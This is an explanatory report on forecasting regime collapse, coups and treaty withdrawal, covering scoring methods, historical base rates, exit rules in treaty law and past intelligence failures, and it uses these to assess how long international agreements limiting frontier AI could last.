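# How well regime collapse and treaty exit can be forecast, and what this means for international AI agreements

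## What is being forecast, and how are forecasts scored?

Several researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These treaties would require the United States, China and perhaps a few other powers to keep their commitments for years or decades. No such treaty exists. Diplomacy has so far produced smaller agreements, such as the one the United States and China reached in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

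The proposals differ on how long the parties should commit themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) as a treaty of unlimited duration, which a party could leave on 12 months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, which NATO's members and China would accept and could then extend by two years. Both designs rely on a forecast that the other governments, or their successors, will comply. Under the unlimited treaty, that forecast has to hold in 2050, for example, while under the shorter agreement it has to hold for only five years.

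Political scientists and forecasters have predicted events like regime collapse and treaty exit for decades. A treaty drafter can learn something from their record, provided the drafter knows which events they predicted and how the forecasts were scored.

### Leaders, regimes, states and treaties

A regime is the basic set of rules, written and unwritten, that determines who can rule a country and how one ruler replaces another. Regime change replaces these rules, for example through a coup, a revolution or a transition to democracy. Iran's regime changed in 1979, when clerics overthrew the Shah and built a theocracy. A regime can outlast many leaders, so leader turnover can happen without regime change. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, they hoped to bring down his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle,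 took over and governed by the same rules.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, cataloged 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to regime change. Researchers who count every ousted leader as a regime collapse underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half. Counting only transitions to democracy as regime collapse overestimates how long autocratic regimes survive by 100%.

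State collapse goes further, because central authority over a country disappears or the state itself breaks up. The Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with the United States in July 1991 and had ceased to exist by the end of the year. Some statistical studies forecast several such events together as "instability onset". The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, defines this as the start of a civil war, an adverse regime change, a genocide or a state collapse.

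Treaty exit, a state's formal withdrawal from a treaty, requires none of these upheavals. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 under the same constitution it had when it signed in 1972. Commitments also end, or lapse in practice, without withdrawal. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, and New START has since expired. States can also violate treaties in secret. Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

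Scholars disagree about where one regime ends and the next begins. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime almost exactly as Geddes and colleagues do but sets a lower bar for what counts as a substantial change of rules. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, whereas Djuve and colleagues record breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Over the country-years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. Estimates of how often regimes fall therefore depend heavily on which data set they use.

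### Questions that have an answer

"All political regimes eventually die," Djuve and colleagues write. A prediction that a regime will fall one day is therefore almost certain to be right, but it is uninformative. Brian Martin, writing for Waging Nonviolence, a website about protest movements, points out that such a prediction gives no date and does not define "collapse", which could mean the president stepping down, a new system replacing the old one, or the government splitting into warring groups.

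The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting studies since the 1980s, uses a stricter check. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which he wrote with Karvetski and others, calls it the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words meant. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked experts whether various states would become nuclear powers, defined as making an official declaration backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. Without that definition, it would have been unclear how to score Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never declared them.

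### Scoring ten invented countries

Suppose three people forecast whether each of ten invented countries will undergo regime change within five years, and two of the ten do. Anna knows only the base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable cases. Here it is one in five, so she gives every country 20%. Ben gives 50% to four countries that look shaky to him, including the two that undergo regime change, and 0% to the other six. Carla gives those two 90% and the other eight 60%.

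Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Anna gave ten countries a 20% chance each and two fell, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is too, since half of the countries he put at 50% fell and none of those he put at 0% did. Carla is badly calibrated, since none of the eight countries she put at 60% fell.

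Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the forecaster ranked a randomly chosen country that fell above a randomly chosen country that did not, with ties counting half. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. Carla gets all 16 right and scores 1. Ben gets 12 right and ties on 4, so he scores 14/16, or 0.875. Anna ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

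The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 50% for four, 0% for six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
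| Carla | 90% for two, 60% for eight | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1 |

The middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the score:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and how often the event happened when they gave it. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separated the risky cases from the safe ones. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases in which the event happened. It depends only on the events, so here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every forecaster.

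Anna's forecasts are calibrated, but she gives all ten countries the same probability, so they don't help anyone decide which ones to worry about. Carla ranks the countries perfectly but has the worst Brier score of the three. Her fault is easier to correct, because someone who had followed her forecasts for long enough could learn to read her 60% as "no". No adjustment can produce a ranking from Anna's identical numbers.

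Researchers favor the Brier score partly because it is strictly proper. *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines this to mean that a forecaster's expected score is best only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. If the real chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% expects a score of 0.16. Saying 0% to look decisive worsens the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% to look cautious worsens it to 0.25.

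Brier scores can make forecasters of rare events look skilled when they aren't. A forecaster who always states the base rate q scores q(1 − q) on average (*PredictaBoard*, 2025), which is tiny when q is small. For an event that occurs in 1% of cases, this forecaster scores 0.0099, and one who always says "never" scores 0.01. Both scores are far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but neither forecaster has shown any skill. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base-rate score on the same questions.

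The AUROC can be inflated in a different way, by adding easy cases. If we add ten stable countries like Norway to the list and Ben gives them all 0%, his AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.94, although his forecasts for the original countries are no better. Tetlock and colleagues left such cases out of their nuclear questions, remarking that it took no genius to rate Pakistan a greater proliferation risk than Ireland. Among the states they included, 12% of the 25-year questions ended in a new declared nuclear power, and they note that adding all 200 or so of the world's states would have lowered that base rate.

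They also report a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives probability f to an event that then happens scores −ln(f), so a forecast of zero for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. Their participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. They report that the rounding barely changed the Brier scores but had a large effect on the logarithmic scores whenever an event forecast at zero took place.

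### Small risks over many years

The difference between 1% and zero, nearly invisible in a Brier score, becomes large over the life of a treaty. The annual hazard, p, is the probability that something still standing at the start of a year ends during that year. The chance that it survives one year is 1 − p, and the chance that it survives T years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. So the chance that it ends at some point within T years is

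1 − (1 − p)^T

A constant 1% annual risk compounds to 4.9% over 5 years, 9.6% over 10 years, 26% over 30 years and 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues calculate the century figure for a hypothetical 1% annual risk of nuclear war.

People are bad at calculating how a 1% yearly risk accumulates over a century. Some add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Tetlock and colleagues report that the tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates is well replicated. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake for anyone drafting a treaty without an end date.

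The formula above covers one signatory, but an agreement may have several pivotal parties, meaning signatories whose departure would by itself defeat the agreement's purpose. If two such parties each have a 1% chance of leaving per year, independently of each other, the 30-year risk that at least one leaves is 45%, compared with 26% for a single party.

The formula also assumes that the hazard stays constant, that each year is independent of the last, and that the forecaster knows p. Suppose a country is equally likely to be completely stable (p = 0) or somewhat fragile (p = 2%). The average hazard in the first year is still 1%, but the 30-year risk is about 23% rather than 26%, because a country that has survived for a while is probably one of the stable ones.

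### How many forecasts it takes

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a regime a 10% chance of falling this year and it falls, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and an unlikely event happened. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, likewise notes that a forecasting system can only be judged over many cases. Even with a full year of forecasts to check, the study had less evidence on the heaviest and rarest downpours.

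Scoring forecasts of rare political events takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual hazard at 1%, and no event occurs in 100 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That outcome has a 37% chance if the true hazard is 1%, and still a 13% chance if it is 2%. Telling the two hazards apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,000 country-years, over which a 1% hazard should produce about 10 events, give or take 3, and a 2% hazard about 20, give or take 4.

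The world's states supply 1,000 country-years in about five years, but five great powers would take two centuries. Nobody can therefore check a forecaster's calibration on the handful of states that would matter most to an AI treaty. At best, one can check it on the rest of the world and assume that it carries over. Even the worldwide count overstates the evidence, since Djuve and colleagues find that regime breakdowns come in waves, and regimes that fall in the same wave are not fully independent tests.

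*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration, where the average forecast matches the overall frequency, as a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is clearly doing something wrong. Anna passes, but that proves less than it seems to.

### The lawful ways out of a treaty

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the rules for leaving a treaty. Its Article 54 allows a party to withdraw either under the treaty's own terms or at any time if all the parties consent.

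Most states that leave a treaty rely on its own terms. These may set an expiry date, as in START, which had a 15-year term that the parties could extend by five years. They may also include a withdrawal clause, which is often conditional. The ABM Treaty and START both let a party leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a two-party treaty ends when one party leaves, while a treaty with many parties normally continues among the rest. An AI agreement with many parties could therefore remain legally in force after a pivotal party left, but it would achieve little.

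Withdrawal clauses usually set a notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking legal effect. How long it should be depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a state needs, once it stops complying, to build what the agreement forbids. Finke applies similar reasoning to non-signatories and settles on four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier AI data center so far took about that long and signatories should have time to stay ahead of a non-signatory that has just started building one.

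If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, a party must give at least 12 months' notice. Helfer describes this wording as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who helped prepare the drafts, had wanted a list of treaty types, including disarmament treaties, that would continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. An AI treaty would probably have belonged on that list. The final text has no list, so the parties to a treaty without an exit clause would be left to argue about its nature.

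Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state may not invoke a change caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that an AI agreement would most likely meet these conditions if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. That seems doubtful, because this is among the first dangers negotiators would raise, so the parties would have foreseen it.

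Article 60 also lets any party suspend its own obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party, which is roughly what would happen if one signatory of an AI treaty began to race. A change of regime is not by itself a ground for leaving.

These rules do not settle every dispute. The United States has never ratified the Convention, and Helfer calls it an open question whether its exit rules bind states as customary law. He also says that a state which leaves improperly and stops complying remains a party and may be in breach. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN secretary-general rejected the attempt. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and many of the other parties still do not recognize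 that exit. The question "Did any state leave the treaty in 2003?" therefore fails the clairvoyance test, and whoever writes a forecasting question about treaty exit has to decide beforehand whose judgment will settle the answer.

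## How often do governments, regimes and states fall?

Leaders fall more often than regimes, and regimes more often than states. The annual rates, which researchers measured over different periods, range from about one in four for leaders to less than one in a thousand for states.

### From leaders to states

Version 4.1 of Archigos, a data set compiled by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, lists the people who effectively led each independent state from 1875 to the end of 2015. *Archigos* (2025), a copy packaged for statistical software, contains 3,409 spells in office over roughly 14,700 country-years, so a state gets a new leader about every four years on average. Many of these changes result from ordinary elections. Geddes and colleagues calculate from the same data that the average time to a leader's ouster in autocracies is about seven years.

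Autocratic regimes had a median lifespan of 14 years between 1946 and 2010, but only eight for both military regimes and personalist ones, which concentrate power in a single ruler. Djuve and colleagues use a lower threshold for regime change, which would roughly double the rate of breakdown. In their longer series, the rate also varies widely over time. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, and the share was nearly as high in the years right after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% broke down each year. The latest calm period in their data began around 1995.

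Some coups bring down a regime, while others only replace one officer with another from the same circle. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) counts open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove a country's leader, and treats an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A tally of its data gives 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, in a little over 12,000 country-years. Powell and Thyne still update the list, most recently after an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and have announced substantial revisions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 "realized" coups from 1945 to early 2026, nearly twice as many successes, and its five extra years of coverage cannot explain the gap.

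Constitutions have the longest record. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 of them from 1789 to 2006 and estimated that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. But a new constitution is an imperfect sign of a new regime. About half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to authoritarian rule have a new constitution within three years before or after. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844 under almost continuous authoritarian rule, while Chile kept Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with many amendments, after it became a democracy. The Comparative Constitutions Project has extended the series through 2025 (*Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*), adding only four new constitutions but 74 amendments.

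State death is much rarer. Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* defines it as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945 this happened about once every three years. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so each state's risk was roughly 0.5% a year. Most of these deaths were by conquest, and *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) finds that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945.

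States still dissolve and merge. Geddes and colleagues list five communist states that disappeared within a few years of 1988: Czechoslovakia, East Germany, South Yemen, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Even counting earlier cases such as South Vietnam in 1975, on average less than 0.1% of states have disappeared each year since 1950.

The Political Instability Task Force's figure doesn't match any one of these categories. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, identified 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, or 1.9% a year. It treated events less than five years apart as one episode. It left out peaceful transitions to democracy, such as Spain's after Franco died, but included civil wars that the regime survived. Only 44 of the 141 episodes consisted of regime change alone, while 71 combined several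 kinds of instability.

### The same rates over 10 and 30 years

If a government, regime or state has a constant probability p of falling each year, the probability that it falls during a T-year treaty is 1 − (1 − p)^T. A median lifespan of m years corresponds to a constant annual probability of 1 − 0.5^(1/m), so a median of 14 years implies 4.8% a year.

| Event | Source and period | Annual rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
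|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leader | Archigos, 1875–2015 | 23% | 93% | over 99% |
| End of an autocratic regime | Geddes and colleagues, 1946–2010 | 4.8% | 39% | 77% |
| End of a constitution | Elkins and colleagues, 1789–2006 | 3.8% | 32% | 69% |
| Successful coup | Powell and Thyne, since 1950 | 2.0% | 19% | 46% |
| Instability onset | Goldstone and colleagues, 1955–2003 | 1.9% | 17% | 44% |
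| State death, before 1945 | Fazal, 1816–1945 | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| State death, recent | Cases named above, since 1950 | under 0.1% | under 1% | under 3% |

### Why the average country is a poor guide

The 44% chance of instability is for a hypothetical country whose risk is average and never changes. Risk differs greatly between kinds of regime. Geddes and colleagues put the annual failure rate at about 2% for monarchies and 13% for military dictatorships. Over 30 years, those rates compound to a 45% chance of failure for a monarchy and 98% for a military dictatorship.

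Averaging such groups before compounding overstates the danger, as with the stable and the fragile country earlier. If half of a set of regimes face the 2% annual risk and half the 13% risk, the average is 7.5%, which compounds to 90% over 30 years, but only 72% of the regimes would be expected to fall. The coup figures in the table have the same problem, because 11 countries account for 31% of all attempts since 1950, including 23 in Bolivia alone.

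Djuve and colleagues find that regimes partway between democracy and autocracy break down more often than full democracies or full autocracies. They also find that breakdowns are more common in poor countries and in countries with slow growth. The link with income weakens when they compare each country only with itself over time, so part of it may reflect other lasting differences between rich and poor countries. Neither income nor being partway between democracy and autocracy clearly explains breakdowns caused by wars between states. In Goldstone and colleagues' forecasting model, regime type was the strongest predictor of instability.

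A regime's age matters too, though the evidence conflicts on how. Djuve and colleagues describe regimes as typically more fragile in their early years. Elkins and colleagues found in 2007 that constitutions are most at risk around ages 10 and 35 and start to settle only near 50. An excerpt from their 2009 book, in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), instead shows a single peak at age 15, when 2.7% end each year, and a decline to 2% by age 50. Those rates are inconsistent with the median lifespan of 19 years attributed to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. If the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, at least 59% of constitutions would still be in force at age 19, so the shape of the curve is more believable than the rates.

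Premodern states, by contrast, faced a risk of ending that rose steeply over about their first two centuries and then leveled off. This finding comes from a study of 324 states over five millennia, described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

Even if the risk of collapse really does decline with age, institutions are not necessarily growing stronger. Fragile regimes collapse first, so those that reach old age may have been sturdier from the start. This distinction hardly matters for a treaty while the same regimes stay in power. But if one falls, its successor starts young, and the drafters can no longer rely on the old regime's record.

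The averages also change over time. Goldstone and colleagues count 35 new episodes of instability in the decade to 1974 and 17 between 1995 and 2003, even though the number of states had grown.

### Nuclear-armed states

An AI agreement would depend mainly on a few large powers, and countries like Bolivia or Haiti are a poor basis for forecasting how stable those powers will be. States with nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since they include the United States and China and are exceptionally dangerous to invade. Ten states have had nuclear weapons, for a total of about 505 state-years up to 2026.

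| State | Armed since | State-years | Regime changes and break-ups while armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 | None |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 | Break-up in 1991; arguably also 1993 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 74 | None |
| France | 1960 | 66 | None |
| China | 1964 | 62 | None |
| Israel | about 1967 | 59 | None |
| India | 1998 | 28 | Arguably a slide into autocracy |
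| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 | Coup in 1999; return to elected government in 2008 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 | None |
| South Africa | about 1980, until about 1990 | 10 | None |

Each starting date is that of the country's first nuclear test, except for Israel, which has never declared its weapons, and South Africa, which secretly built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Starting India's count at its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, would add 24 state-years and include Indira Gandhi's suspension of elections from 1975 to 1977. The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which briefly had Soviet weapons on their soil but did not control their use.

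The Soviet Union in 1991 clearly counts as a regime change in a nuclear-armed state, since both the regime and the state ended. Pakistan in 1999 is nearly as clear a case, because General Pervez Musharraf overthrew an elected government that October, 17 months after the country's first nuclear tests. Elections in 2008 ended the regime he had founded, so that year also counts if regime change includes transitions to democracy.

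Whether two other cases count depends on the threshold. In 1993, Boris Yeltsin sent tanks against Russia's parliament and brought in a new constitution with a much stronger presidency. India was a democracy when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem, a Swedish institute that scores countries on democracy, now classes it as an autocracy. A test based only on whether elections still decide who governs might exclude both cases.

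The United States raises a similar question. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The count here excludes that decline, because a lower score does not by itself mean that the rules for who can rule have changed.

The range of plausible rates is very wide because there are so few events. The 95% range in the next table covers the constant annual rates that could reasonably have produced the observed number of events in 505 state-years.

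| What counts | Events | Annual rate (95% range) | Within 10 years | Within 30 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of the state | 1 | 0.2% (0.005–1.1%) | 2% | 6% (0.2–28%) |
| Adding the 1999 coup | 2 | 0.4% (0.05–1.4%) | 4% | 11% (1–35%) |
| Adding Pakistan's return to elected government | 3 | 0.6% (0.1–1.7%) | 6% | 16% (4–41%) |
| Adding Russia in 1993 and India | 5 | 1.0% (0.3–2.3%) | 10% | 26% (9–50%) |

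The central estimate varies fivefold depending on the definition. The uncertainty from chance alone is larger, since with two events the top of the range is almost 30 times the bottom. The events are also not a random sample from ten similar countries. Pakistan had two of the three clearest regime changes in only 28 state-years, and it would probably not be a pivotal party to an AI treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had one undisputed event, the Soviet collapse, in 360 state-years.

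The United States and China have 143 state-years between them and no events. That record is too short to show that their risk is close to zero. If the true rate were 2.1% a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of such a record, and that rate compounds to a 47% risk over 30 years.

Counting only the years when a state has the bomb also leaves out two close cases. France's Fourth Republic fell in 1958, less than two years before the first French test, and white-minority rule in South Africa ended in 1994, a few years after the country dismantled its weapons. Including both would raise the count of clear regime changes and break-ups from three to five.

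The rate was much higher in the early twentieth century. From 1900 to 1945 there were eight great powers: Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. Over about 340 state-years, they had at least nine regime changes or break-ups: Russia in 1917, Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1918, Italy in 1922, Germany in 1933, France in 1940, Italy in 1943, and Germany and Japan in 1945. That is 2.6% a year, or a 55% chance of at least one over 30 years. Seven of the nine came with defeat or exhaustion in a world war.

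Whether the earlier rate still applies therefore depends largely on whether another world war could happen. The figures since 1945 are the better guide if nuclear weapons have made such a war very unlikely for the states that own them, but they are too low if the absence of a world war since then owes much to luck. A defensible range for a large nuclear power is about 0.1% to 2% a year, or a 3% to 45% risk over 30 years.

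## Did experts foresee the collapses that mattered most?

Base rates leave a treaty drafter with a lot of uncertainty. Country specialists might reduce it, because they know things that base rates leave out, such as who commands the army and whether the ruler is ill. Their record is easiest to check for collapses in which the United States had a great deal at stake, because many of the American forecasts have since become public through declassification, leaks or official inquiries.

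### Iran, 1977–1979

Two years before Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi fled Iran, the US State Department's intelligence bureau expected the country to have "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". It also reported that he was in fine health, but he had lymphatic cancer, which almost no one knew. Byrne (2019) published the forecast in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* for the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that collects declassified records.

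Protests spread across Iran in 1978. That August, according to Open Briefing's *Why the United States was caught off-guard on Iran*, the CIA judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years. He left Iran on January 16, 1979, and his last government fell on February 11.

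Some officials did better. In September 1978 the intelligence agencies drafted a joint forecast, known as a National Intelligence Estimate, in which they conceded that the dynasty might not survive the next several months without major concessions. They noted that Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who later led the revolution, had called for a theocracy for years. Byrne could not establish whether a final version ever reached policymakers. In October Henry Precht, an Iran specialist at the State Department, gave British officials a bleak forecast, which they and his own superiors thought was badly wrong. In November the American ambassador, who had long supported the Shah, cabled that only the military still seemed to back him. The useful warnings came about two to five months before the end.

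The CIA commissioned an inquiry into what had gone wrong in its analysis of Iran. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) found that analysts had assumed the Shah would crack down if the protests became dangerous, so they took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not dangerous. The US government had also accepted his demand that American intelligence officers avoid the opposition. According to the historian Ray Takeyh, CIA director Stansfield Turner admitted that the agency had not forecast that a 78-year-old cleric would unite the Shah's opponents.

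Khomeini did not foresee it either. In the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest, according to *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989). As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Kuran, an economist, also writes that until the revolution the major intelligence organizations expected the Shah to survive, but this is too strong, given the draft estimate and the ambassador's cable.

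### The Soviet bloc, 1988–1991

In late 1988 Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, told Congress that the agency had never really studied whether the Soviet Union might be heading for political transformation. If it had, he said, it could not have published the study, and people would have called for him to be fired. His testimony appears in *At Cold War's End*, a 1999 CIA history released with declassified forecasts.

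Earlier that year the intelligence agencies had described three "extreme" scenarios for Eastern Europe: a popular upheaval, reform that went further than Moscow's own, and a conservative backlash against reform. All three happened, on a larger scale than the agencies had imagined. By the end of 1989 communist rule had collapsed across most of the region. The Soviet Union lasted until December 1991.

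| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for the Soviet Union | Months before it dissolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | CIA's Soviet analysts | Continuing crises, with the gravest threat from ethnic violence and secession | 27 |
| November 1989 | All agencies jointly | Turmoil "manageable" for the next two years | 25 |
| November 1989 | CIA, dissenting | A significant chance that Mikhail Gorbachev progressively loses control | 25 |
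| November 1990 | All agencies jointly | Old order in its "death throes", but deterioration short of anarchy most likely in the next year | 13 |
| April 1991 | CIA's Soviet analysts | Empire breaking down, and hard-liners may try to seize power | 8 |
| July 1991 | All agencies jointly | Communist Party probably swept from power within five years | 5 |

Hard-liners attempted their coup in August 1991, and its failure ended the party's rule and then the Soviet Union. The CIA's historians conclude that the estimates often foresaw an event but misjudged how long it would take. The agency has an interest in judging its own record generously, but the dates support this conclusion. The verdict still depends heavily on which forecast a critic picks, because the document that carried the CIA's dissent also carried the agencies' joint judgment that the turmoil was manageable.

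Officials have disagreed about whether the warnings were useful. Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, did not recall one precise enough to act on. His deputy, Robert Gates, recalled sending Bush a memo in the summer of 1990 that cited the CIA's warnings, according to The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated*. Both memories could be accurate, because a forecast of deepening turmoil can be too imprecise for a president to act on.

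The administration did act on its doubts, however, in two ways that did not require knowing when Gorbachev would fall. It set up a secret group under Condoleezza Rice to plan for a Soviet collapse, and it tried to reach as many agreements as it could that would outlast a change of leadership.

In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to destroy it by about then. He was seven years too early and wrong about the cause, but he still came closer than most professional forecasters did at that distance.

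### The Arab uprisings of 2011

On January 25, 2011, as mass protests began in Cairo, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called the Egyptian government stable. On the same day the head of Israeli military intelligence told a parliamentary committee that he saw no threat to it. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later. Tunisia's president had already fled, less than a month after a street vendor set himself on fire in protest.

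Before the Arab uprisings, academic specialists had mostly been trying to explain why Arab autocracies lasted so long. *Never out of Now* (Shamaileh, 2019) describes how the uprisings forced them to reconsider. In a self-critical 2011 essay, the political scientist Gregory Gause argued that his field had given too little thought to differences between Arab armies. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies let their presidents fall, while Syria's mostly fought for Bashar al-Assad.

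Kuran came closer than most to foreseeing the Arab uprisings. In 1998 he wrote that if a movement toppled one Arab autocracy, it might encourage hidden dissidents elsewhere and set off a domino effect, but he did not name a country or a date.

Once the Arab Spring had begun, other forecasters overestimated its effects. In December 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, predicted that the Assad family would lose power within weeks, and a senior American diplomat called Assad a dead man walking. Assad ruled for another 13 years. Shamaileh compared Sudanese survey answers from before and after the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions and found that people criticized their government less afterward. He attributes this to fear of a successful uprising among people who had recently lived through a long civil war.

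### Kabul, 2021, and Damascus, 2024

In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that American troops would leave Afghanistan by September. US intelligence agencies had thought the Afghan government might last up to two years after a withdrawal. In June, as the Taliban took district after district, they cut that estimate to as little as six months. On July 8 Biden called a Taliban takeover of the whole country "highly unlikely". Five days later, 23 American diplomats in Kabul warned in a confidential dissent cable that the government could collapse soon after the troops left. By August 10 officials were saying the government could fall within 30 to 90 days. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, while American troops were still there.

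The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a US government watchdog, later concluded that the most important cause of the Afghan forces' collapse was the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors. Afghan soldiers had relied on both. The government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but that figure was a poor guide to how many would fight once they expected to lose.

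Damascus fell with even less warning. By 2024, governments that had once tried to isolate Assad were restoring relations with him. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023, and Italy was sending back an ambassador. Rebels attacked near Aleppo on November 27, 2024, and held most of the city within three days. By December 7, American officials were telling reporters that the regime could fall within days. Assad fled to Moscow the next morning. The evidence on Syria is thinner than the evidence on Iran or the Soviet Union because it consists mostly of what governments did and what unnamed officials told journalists.

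### Kuran's explanation

Kuran argues that this kind of revolution is inherently surprising. People who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, a habit he calls preference falsification. A regime that most people privately hate can therefore look secure.

In his 1989 model each person has a private preference x, from 0 (fully for the government) to 1 (fully for the opposition), and expects a share S of the population to back the opposition. Publicly supporting each side is worth:

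Government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F stand for the rewards of belonging to a side, such as camaraderie and protection, which grow with its size. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views. The model leaves out the benefits of the revolution itself, because one person's choice hardly affects whether it succeeds. People switch sides once the second total exceeds the first.

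If f and F are the same straight line and belonging and honesty count equally, the condition reduces to S > 1 − x, so a person's threshold is 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 joins when they expect more than 10% of the population to be in opposition, while someone at 0.3 joins only when they expect more than 70%.

*Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) illustrates the consequences with an example of ten people. Each number in the table below is the percentage of the population that must be protesting before that person joins. The third row is a variation added here.

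| Society | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Final size of the protest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, **20**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 person |
| One threshold lowered | 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 people |
| Another threshold raised | 0, **10**, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 people |

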